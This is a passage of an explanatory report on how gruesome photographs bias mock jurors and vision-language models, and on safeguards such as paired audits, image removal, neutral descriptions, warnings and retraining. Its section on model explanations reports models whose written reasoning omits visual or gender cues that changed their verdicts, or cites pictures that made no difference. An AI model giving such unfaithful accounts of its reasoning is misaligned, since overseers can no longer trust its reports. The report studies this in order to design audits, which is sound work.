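An operator can show a vision-language model the same case with and without an image, as long as each version goes into a fresh conversation with no memory of the others. This is called paired testing. Because each case is compared with itself, differences between easy and hard cases cancel out. A mock juror can't be tested this way, because someone who has seen a photo of a severed leg can't go back and judge the case without it.

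Suppose a model judges 100 cases with both images and gives 45 adverse verdicts with the neutral ones and 55 with the inflammatory ones. If these were separate groups of cases, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 16 percent of the time. But suppose only 16 verdicts changed, of which 13 became adverse and 3 became favorable. McNemar's test, which Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) used in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, counts only these changes:

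χ² = (13 − 3)² / (13 + 3) = 6.25

Chance would produce a result this lopsided only about 1 percent of the time. With the same pattern of changes, a paired test needs about 125 cases for 80 percent power, compared with 390 per condition for separate groups. This advantage shrinks if randomness in the model's answers makes many verdicts change in both directions.

For models that answer without reasoning first, the operator may be able to read the probability of each verdict directly, which removes the randomness of sampling and shows how far the probability shifted in each case. When that isn't possible, Miller recommends running each case several times and averaging the results. Setting the model to always give its most probable answer also removes the randomness, but it hides the size of the shift. A picture that raised the probability of "liable" from 60 to 90 percent would leave the verdict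 unchanged, even though one that raised it from 49 to 51 percent would reverse it.

The audit itself also needs to be checked. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether retraining had changed models' behavior and began by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be about zero, and a larger one means something is wrong with the measurement. An operator can do the same check by comparing two runs of the neutral-image version.

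Kaplan also stated how large a change a test could miss, without which a finding of "no significant effect" means little. With 390 separate cases per condition, a finding of no difference would have a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way. An operator who can tolerate a change of at most 3 points would need about 2,100 cases per condition just to reduce the margin to that size.

Another of Kaplan's results is a reason to run the audit with the model's reasoning both on and off. After training on medical advice that was partly harmful, a model that reasoned before answering looked almost unaffected until the harmful share reached 90 percent. With reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as that share grew. Images may not have the same effect, but operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and audit results from one setting may not hold in the other.

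### Which cases should depend on the picture?

An operator has to know which cases a picture ought to influence. *MM-SCALE*, first released in February 2026, provides human labels for this. Its raters, usually three for each action, said whether they had relied mainly on the text, the image or both. Cases labeled "text" could test for improper influence, with those labeled "image" as positive controls.

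The labels are useful but imperfect. Raters agreed 82 percent of the time on text-based judgments and 61 percent of the time on image-based ones. The labels also record what people believed they had relied on, and mock jurors are often wrong about whether a photograph affected them.

The models' high overall ranking scores, between 0.93 and 0.95 out of 1, masked how poorly they ranked actions that shared a picture. On those pairs, a person whose ratings the researchers had held out agreed with the other two raters 72 percent of the time, compared with at most 62 percent for the models. Human disagreement therefore explains only part of the models' poor results. The models did worst when one action depended on the picture alone and the other on picture and text together. Asking them to reason first did not reliably help, partly because they then gave more actions the same rating.

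The researchers also had another model judge which evidence each written explanation relied on. In cases where people had needed the picture, 54 to 79 percent of the explanations relied on the text alone or on no specific evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of such explanations, although it almost never invented visual details to support a verdict.

### Why the model's explanation is not enough

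Asking the model whether the photograph affected its verdict would take much less work but is unreliable, because an explanation can cite a picture that made no difference. *MM-SCALE* tested this by replacing the picture with a gray patch in cases whose explanations seemed to depend on it. The rating changed by at least one point in only 31 to 44 percent of those cases, depending on the model. When the text was removed from cases whose explanations depended on text, the rating changed in 49 to 66 percent. A gray patch can itself affect a model's rating, so some of the changes after the picture was replaced may not show that the picture mattered.

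Explanations can also leave out a picture's influence. Balasubramanian and colleagues asked models which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, then added visual cues unrelated to distance, such as a thicker outline around one object. Some models changed their answers to follow the cue, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the outline's thickness. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning generally mentioned cues more often, though they mentioned visual cues less often than written ones.

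In another test, the models classified celebrities as blond or not blond. Their accuracy depended on the person's gender, and many mentioned gender in their reasoning, but none wrote that they had used it to decide. When they classified birds, however, they often wrote that they had relied on the water or land in the background. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models acknowledge a cue when relying on it sounds reasonable. If so, a model is especially unlikely to write that it found a company liable because the wound was horrible. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may disclose such cues more often, but an operator would need the audit to find out.

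Explanations are still useful for finding errors. If a model writes that a victim was shot in the back when the photograph shows a wound in the chest, the operator has found a misreading. To learn whether the misreading changed the verdict, the operator has to correct it and run the case again.

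## Which safeguards work on jurors and on models

When a picture changes verdicts without adding relevant information, the simplest remedy is to withhold it from the juror or model. Milder options include showing the picture in black and white, warning the juror or model, and retraining the model. Any of these milder options can leave the bias in place, and every safeguard, including withholding the picture, can remove something the decision needs.

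### Removing or replacing the picture

Exclusion is the only safeguard certain to stop a photograph from influencing jurors. Its effect can be roughly estimated from mock-jury experiments, in which comparison groups that learned about the injuries without gruesome photographs convicted slightly less often on average. If the parties have stipulated to everything a photograph proves about fault, as in the guardrail case, jurors who decide fault without it lose almost no relevant information.

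A judge who thinks jurors need to see something can allow a drawing or a 3D model instead. *The effect of different imaging techniques for the visualisation of evidence* (Errickson, Fawcett and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of showing a fractured skull. The 91 participants listened to a mock trial about a man with a severe head injury and decided whether he had fallen or the defendant had pushed him.

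| How jurors saw the skull | Voted guilty | Said they understood the technical language |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 6 of 24 (25%) | 79% |
| 3D model on a screen | 8 of 34 (24%) | 88% |
| 3D-printed model passed around | 15 of 33 (45%) | 94% |

Errickson and colleagues recommend 3D imaging because it helps jurors follow technical language, but chance could explain the differences in both columns. The printed model is more worrying because guilty votes were almost twice as common with it as with photographs. Most people who voted guilty mentioned the force needed to break the skull, although nobody in the trial had discussed force. Some jurors evidently drew their own conclusions from what they saw.

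The experiment had no group that only heard the testimony, so it can't show whether any of the three aids was less prejudicial than testimony alone. It also used a dry skull from an archaeological dig, which is much less disturbing than an autopsy photograph.

Replicas can be upsetting too. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom* (2025), Fawcett, Ball and colleagues gave 13 students a printed copy of a real murder victim's skull, with bullet holes, and recorded their deliberations. The students found it useful for understanding the wounds but also "realistic and creepy". The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether photographs would have disturbed them more. Printed models can also miss fine fracture lines, and drawings may leave out much more. In *State v. Gray*, the pathologist's diagrams did not show the bleeding that made the photographs worth admitting.

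For a VLM, exclusion means deleting the image from the input. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues found this far more effective than telling the model which picture to use. Deletion is therefore the best-supported safeguard for models too, as long as the image contains nothing relevant.

If it does contain something relevant, somebody has to write a neutral description before the model reaches a verdict. The nearest thing to a test of this is the caption mode in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, where models described each dilemma picture and then answered from their own text. For LLaMA-3.2-90B, captioning undid about 60 percent of the picture's effect on how the model treated killing one person as a means of saving others. For LLaVA-v1.6-34B, it undid about 80 percent of the effect on how the model treated personal benefit. (Both figures use the logarithms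 of the reported odds.)

A description of an image can still carry bias into the verdict stage. A model may write "mangled" where a wound's position and length would do, or it may select details that favor one side. A sensible precaution is to give the describing model the picture and a list of the disputed questions, but not the parties' arguments. Both parties could then correct the description, much as they check the summaries in the American Arbitration Association's system.

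Safety filters can also stop a describer from processing an image. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, they blocked 88 of 1,676 emotional pictures for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34 for GPT-4.1. The three newer commercial models in the study blocked none, so the problem is probably shrinking.

### Making the picture less graphic

Printing a photograph in black and white preserves its shapes and most of its detail. This seemed to prevent the prejudice in Salerno's first murder experiment, where only the color photographs increased disgust and convictions.

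According to CONCEPT Professional Training, the direct comparison between the color and black-and-white versions was statistically significant in the first experiment but only marginal in the second. This comparison matters most because one version can have a statistically significant effect while the other narrowly misses significance, even if their true effects are the same.

ASU News reported in 2017 that an Oregon judge had admitted only black-and-white photographs after Salerno testified about the findings. In the later guardrail experiment, however, removing the color did not noticeably reduce the disgust the photograph caused. Salerno and Phalen suggest testing the method again with several photographs, or with pictures of a child or a victim's whole body.

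Showing photographs in black and white may also fail to make jurors fairer, even if it makes them less disgusted. In Salerno's second experiment, black-and-white photographs still made some participants less responsive to a strong defense.

Color can be relevant, too. Salerno recommends black-and-white images when the color and amount of blood don't bear on guilt. Meta's rule on graphic burns depends partly on redness, so a moderator who saw only a grayscale copy could not apply it properly.

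Content moderators have tried stronger filters, mainly to protect themselves rather than their decisions. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring reduced viewers' average distress from 3.4 to 2.3 but made the pictures much harder to interpret. Asked how much they would use each filter at work, participants gave blurring 2.5 and partial blurring 3.5. Another filter reduced negative feelings while keeping the content clear. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) describes a similar tradeoff in earlier research, where gray and blurred pictures could reduce the emotional impact on moderators but the blurred ones were hard to work with.

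Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, had online workers sort blurred pictures to find out how little of an image a person needs to see to classify it correctly. Courts could ask the same about jurors. If a photograph matters only because it shows a boot print on a victim's back, the court can crop it to the boot print, but cropping won't work if jurors need to see the position of the whole body.

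Nobody seems to have published a similar test for VLMs, in which a model judges the same case with a gruesome photograph shown in color, in gray and blurred. Ong found that Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the green shading in a payoff table. A gray copy of the table would presumably have removed that effect and left the numbers readable.

Blurring is riskier because it may make a model rely more on the text beside a photograph, including text written to mislead. Zhou and colleagues found that irrelevant captions misled models more often when the pictures were less clear. Blurring a wound could therefore replace bias from the image with bias from the text.

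### Warning jurors

Judges who admit gruesome photographs usually tell jurors to look at them dispassionately. In *The Influence of Limiting Instructions on Processing and Judgments* (2006), Cush and Goodman-Delahunty gave 108 mock jurors this instruction early, late or not at all. Those who received it early interpreted the evidence more in the defendant's favor, and they convicted significantly less often than either other group.

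The gruesome photographs in this experiment did not bias verdicts compared with neutral ones, so the result can't show that an early warning cancels their influence. The early instruction may just have made people more lenient, which is also a mistake if the defendant is guilty. To show that a warning corrects the bias, an experiment has to find that the warning lowers convictions among people who see gruesome photographs and has little effect on everyone else.

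Thompson and Dennison's *Graphic Evidence of Violence* (2004) has the same limitation. Some students received standard instructions and others instructions about graphic evidence. The special instructions did not change verdicts, but neither did the graphic descriptions.

Salerno and Phalen mention a more promising result from research still in progress in 2020. In a criminal case where gruesome photographs raised convictions, a judge's instruction warning that the photographs could bias jurors appeared to eliminate the increase. This is the right kind of test, but the finding was preliminary. The American Bar Foundation's *The Probative Versus Prejudicial Effect of Gruesome Photographs in Court* describes a project to study such instructions, along with black-and-white copies and group deliberation.

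Merely asking jurors to be fair seems to achieve little. Phalen and colleagues tested judicial rehabilitation, in which a judge asks whether a juror can put any bias aside. In their three studies of civil cases, some participants watched a video of a judge asking this question. Almost all of them said they could, which would have reassured a judge in a real court, and the researchers excluded the 11 who said they could not. People who disliked the defendant still agreed more with unrelated evidence from the plaintiff, and the video did not weaken this tendency.

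The bias in these studies came from feelings about the defendant rather than pictures, so a warning about photographs might work better. Still, the judge's question came before any evidence, which suggests that early timing alone is not enough. Phalen and colleagues also cite research in which requests to avoid bias backfired, and jurors acted on their biases while reporting that they were impartial.

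### Warning models

Ong tried a similar instruction on six VLMs that were playing the Prisoner's Dilemma beside pictures of kind or selfish people. The prompt began its question with the words "Ignoring the image". In a separate test on the three open models, Ong asked for step-by-step reasoning instead. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model defected after a selfish picture than after the kind picture paired with it:

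| Model | No safeguard | Told to ignore the image | Asked to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 0.3 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.1 | 3.1 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.2 | 1.3 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 9.5 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 0.3 | −1.1 | −2.7 |

The instruction reduced bias by a statistically significant amount only in GPT-4o, which had little bias to begin with. Gemini's average bias fell by more, but its results varied so much between pictures that the drop could be due to chance. The instruction barely reduced bias in the two models that had the most.

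Telling Pixtral-12B to ignore the pictures also did not reduce the larger effect of having a picture at all. The model defected much more often with even kind pictures than with none, and its defection rate stayed at 63 percent after the instruction. An operator who compared only kind and selfish pictures would have missed this.

Reasoning worked much better for Qwen and Pixtral, but it also made them defect more after kind pictures. Qwen's defection rate rose from 30 to 57 percent and Pixtral's from 63 to 80 percent. This might be an improvement, since defecting is the better choice in any single round. Ong did not report how often the models defected when they reasoned without a picture, so we can't tell whether reasoning removed the pictures' effect. Ong also prompted the models to consider the other player's thinking and plan ahead, not just to reason.

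Warning models and asking them to reason first both look much less reliable in other experiments. Zhou and colleagues warned seven open models that a caption might be irrelevant and told them to judge from the picture. With the warning, the share of correct answers that captions made wrong rose slightly, from 7.6 to 8.3 percent on the main test and from 27.4 to 29.9 percent with captions written by a person to mislead. Asking the models to reason first raised the figures to 12.0 and 31.8 percent.

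The difference may depend on whether the distraction is a picture or a caption. When it is a picture, as in Ong's game, writing out the rules adds relevant text to the model's reasoning. A model distracted by a caption may instead repeat and elaborate on the misleading text. This is a guess, since the experiments also used different tasks and mostly different models, but it fits the result for Claude Opus 4.5, whose scores changed less in response to an irrelevant picture when it reasoned before grading.

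A safeguard can also appear to work because it lowers accuracy to the same level with or without the image. Cai and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B science questions that needed no picture. Adding an irrelevant or blank image lowered its accuracy from 62 to 56 percent. When the model reasoned step by step, the image made no difference, which would count as a complete success on a measure of bias alone, but accuracy fell to 39 percent with or without the image.

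### Retraining the model

An operator who can change a model's weights doesn't have to depend on instructions. Cai and colleagues trained models on each question both as it stood and with an irrelevant image or text added. Besides rewarding correct answers, they penalized the model when the addition changed its answer probabilities. One form of the penalty is:

penalty = sum over answers of p × ln(p / q)

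Here p is an answer's probability without the irrelevant material, and q is its probability with it. Suppose a model gives a 40 percent probability of liability in the guardrail case from the text alone and 55 percent with the photograph attached. The penalty is 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.55) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.45), or about 0.045. It is zero only if the photograph doesn't change the probability, so training pushes the two probabilities together.

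They also made small changes to the model's internal numbers for the irrelevant material, choosing the changes that would do the most harm, and trained the model to withstand them. They then tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with app screenshots, a type of image that had not been part of the training:

| Text questions | Original model, without and with a screenshot | Retrained model, without and with a screenshot |
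|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.9%, 69.3% | 90.9%, 90.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.3%, 57.0% | 69.8%, 69.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 85.6%, 79.6% | 84.1%, 82.6% |

The last row is the fairest test because the training included questions from the other two sets. In that row, a screenshot lowered the score by 1.5 points after training, down from 6 before, but the score without a screenshot also fell by 1.5 points.

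This is the strongest result so far against the kind of interference that matters when a photograph accompanies a written case. However, the researchers knew in advance that every added image was irrelevant. If a developer applied the same penalty to all autopsy photographs, the model would learn to disregard them even in cases like *Gray*, where they helped show which fight had killed the victim. The training set would need both gruesome photographs that should change the verdict and ones that should not, all reliably labeled. Cai and colleagues did include ordinary questions that required a picture, and accuracy on these rose slightly in the models they tested.

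Zhou and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the model's weights, to resist misleading captions. They added it at half strength to each of seven open models. The share of correct answers that misleading captions turned wrong fell by about half, to 3.7 percent on questions like those in training and 13.6 percent with human-written captions. General accuracy fell by 0.1 points on average and 1.2 points at worst. At three times the chosen strength, however, the worst-affected model lost about 10 points of accuracy.

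This adapter protects visual answers from irrelevant text. A model judging the guardrail case needs protection from irrelevant images instead, and training it to rely on pictures over captions could make a gruesome photograph more influential. The training included some questions that the model had to answer from text, which may limit this side effect.

Park and colleagues also worked on models that rely too heavily on text. They trained graders on about 3,000 sets of three answers: a correct one, a copy with one visual detail changed, and a copy with both that change and faulty reasoning. The graders learned to rank them in that order. Before training, one 7-billion-parameter grader chose the correct answer over the visually wrong one in 76.6 percent of comparisons, and after training it did so in 85.7 percent. Its overall agreement with people when comparing pairs of answers barely changed,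 from 51.4 to 52.0 percent. This training would help a party whose photograph contradicts a fluent account, but it does nothing to stop a photograph from having too much influence.

Hiding parts of the picture from the model has been less successful. In the payoff-table experiment, Ong masked between 50 and 90 percent of Pixtral-12B's visual tokens, starting with those that seemed least important. The influence of the colors weakened only above 70 percent, so the tokens that carried the color were evidently not the ones that seemed least important. The influence stopped being significant at 90 percent, but by 80 percent the model could no longer read the payoffs at all.

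Subtracting a single internal signal, such as the disgust direction that Deng, Ju and colleagues found, might be more precise. Zhou and colleagues tried several methods of this kind against misleading captions and found no shared direction that controlled whether an answer flipped. The only edit that repaired the answers used the model's internal numbers from a run without the caption, and that run already provides the undistracted answer. Disgust may be easier to isolate than distraction in general, but nobody has tested whether removing it protects verdicts.

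### Separating the facts from the decision

Operators who use a commercial model through its interface can't retrain it in these ways, but they can change what it receives and when. They can use one model call to extract facts from a picture and another to decide the case from those facts. They can also ask for one verdict with the picture and one without it, then send the case to a person if the verdicts differ.

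Comparing single answers would produce many false alarms. Suppose a model finds the guardrail company liable 42 percent of the time and the photograph has no effect. Two answers would still disagree 49 percent of the time (2 × 0.42 × 0.58). The operator therefore needs to compare verdict probabilities, or averages over repeated runs.

A real disagreement also doesn't show which verdict is right. The photograph may have prejudiced the model, or the description may have omitted something important. For now, a person has to check. Zhou and colleagues report that an automatic router, which decides when a model should trust added material, worked in their experiments only when they told it in advance which questions were affected.

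The reviewer may be swayed by the same photograph without noticing, as some mock jurors apparently were. One solution is to split the review between two people. The first checks the picture only for relevant facts missing from the description. The second decides the case from the corrected text, without seeing the picture.

A model could also warn the first reviewer that a picture is likely to disgust them. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, models' predictions of how much disgust a picture would cause correlated with people's own ratings at above 0.79. The models tended to overestimate how strongly people would react, so they would probably give too many warnings. The study didn't test this use.

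### The guardrail case, step by step

These safeguards can be combined into one procedure. For the guardrail case, it would run as follows.

1. **List the disputed questions and what the photograph could prove about each.** The photograph is no evidence on the first question, whether the company knowingly sold an unsafe part. It may be evidence on the second, how much the plaintiff should receive.

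2. **Write a neutral description and let both sides correct it.** It might read, "Medical staff are treating the plaintiff's severed leg on a table." The medical expert's testimony already covers the details of the injury.

3. **Decide fault without the photograph.** The model receives the testimony, the company's records and the description. Suppose it puts the probability of liability at 42 percent, so the company wins.

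4. **Decide damages separately, if they arise.** If the parties disagree about the severity of the wound and words can't settle it, the model can see the photograph in a new conversation that concerns only damages. Unlike a jury, the model can decide fault in a conversation that never contained the picture.

5. **Decide fault again with the photograph attached, and compare.** Suppose the probability rises to 51 percent. The photograph has multiplied the odds of liability by 1.4 and reversed the verdict, although the first step found no reason for it to have any effect.

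6. **Have a person look for a missing fact.** If there isn't one, the 42 percent stands. But suppose the reviewer notices a piece of the guardrail at the edge of the photograph, with a stamp showing that it came from the smaller, cheaper design at the center of the lawsuit. If the parties disagree about which design was on that road, the fact belongs in the description. The operator adds it and runs the third step again, still without the photograph.

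The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | Evidence from jurors | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Match the picture to a disputed question | Judges do this, but nobody has measured how well | Proposed |
| Replace the picture with words | Tested, with a small average reduction in convictions | Partly tested, on moral dilemmas and simpler questions |
| Decide fault and damages in separate conversations | Not applicable | Proposed |
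| Compare verdicts with and without the picture | Impossible with the same juror | Tested as a measurement, not as a safeguard |
| Divide the review between two people | Proposed | Not applicable |

The procedure leaves out instructions because they are unreliable with both jurors and models, but a warning is easy to include and may still be worth adding if an audit shows that it helps. The procedure also leaves out black-and-white copies because there is no evidence yet that they help a model. They would still be reasonable in the fourth step if color has no bearing on the severity of the injury.

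Applying the fifth step to every post would be expensive for a platform, since the model has to judge each one at least twice. The operator could reserve it for posts the model is about to remove and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because a picture can also make a model too lenient.

A moderator can't exclude a picture that is itself the alleged violation, but can still divide the work the same way. One model call can be used to check a photograph of a dead man only for what the gore rule covers, such as visible bone. Another can be used to assess incitement from the caption and a neutral description of the photograph. The photograph could then lead to a warning screen without making the caption "Please share" look like a call for violence.
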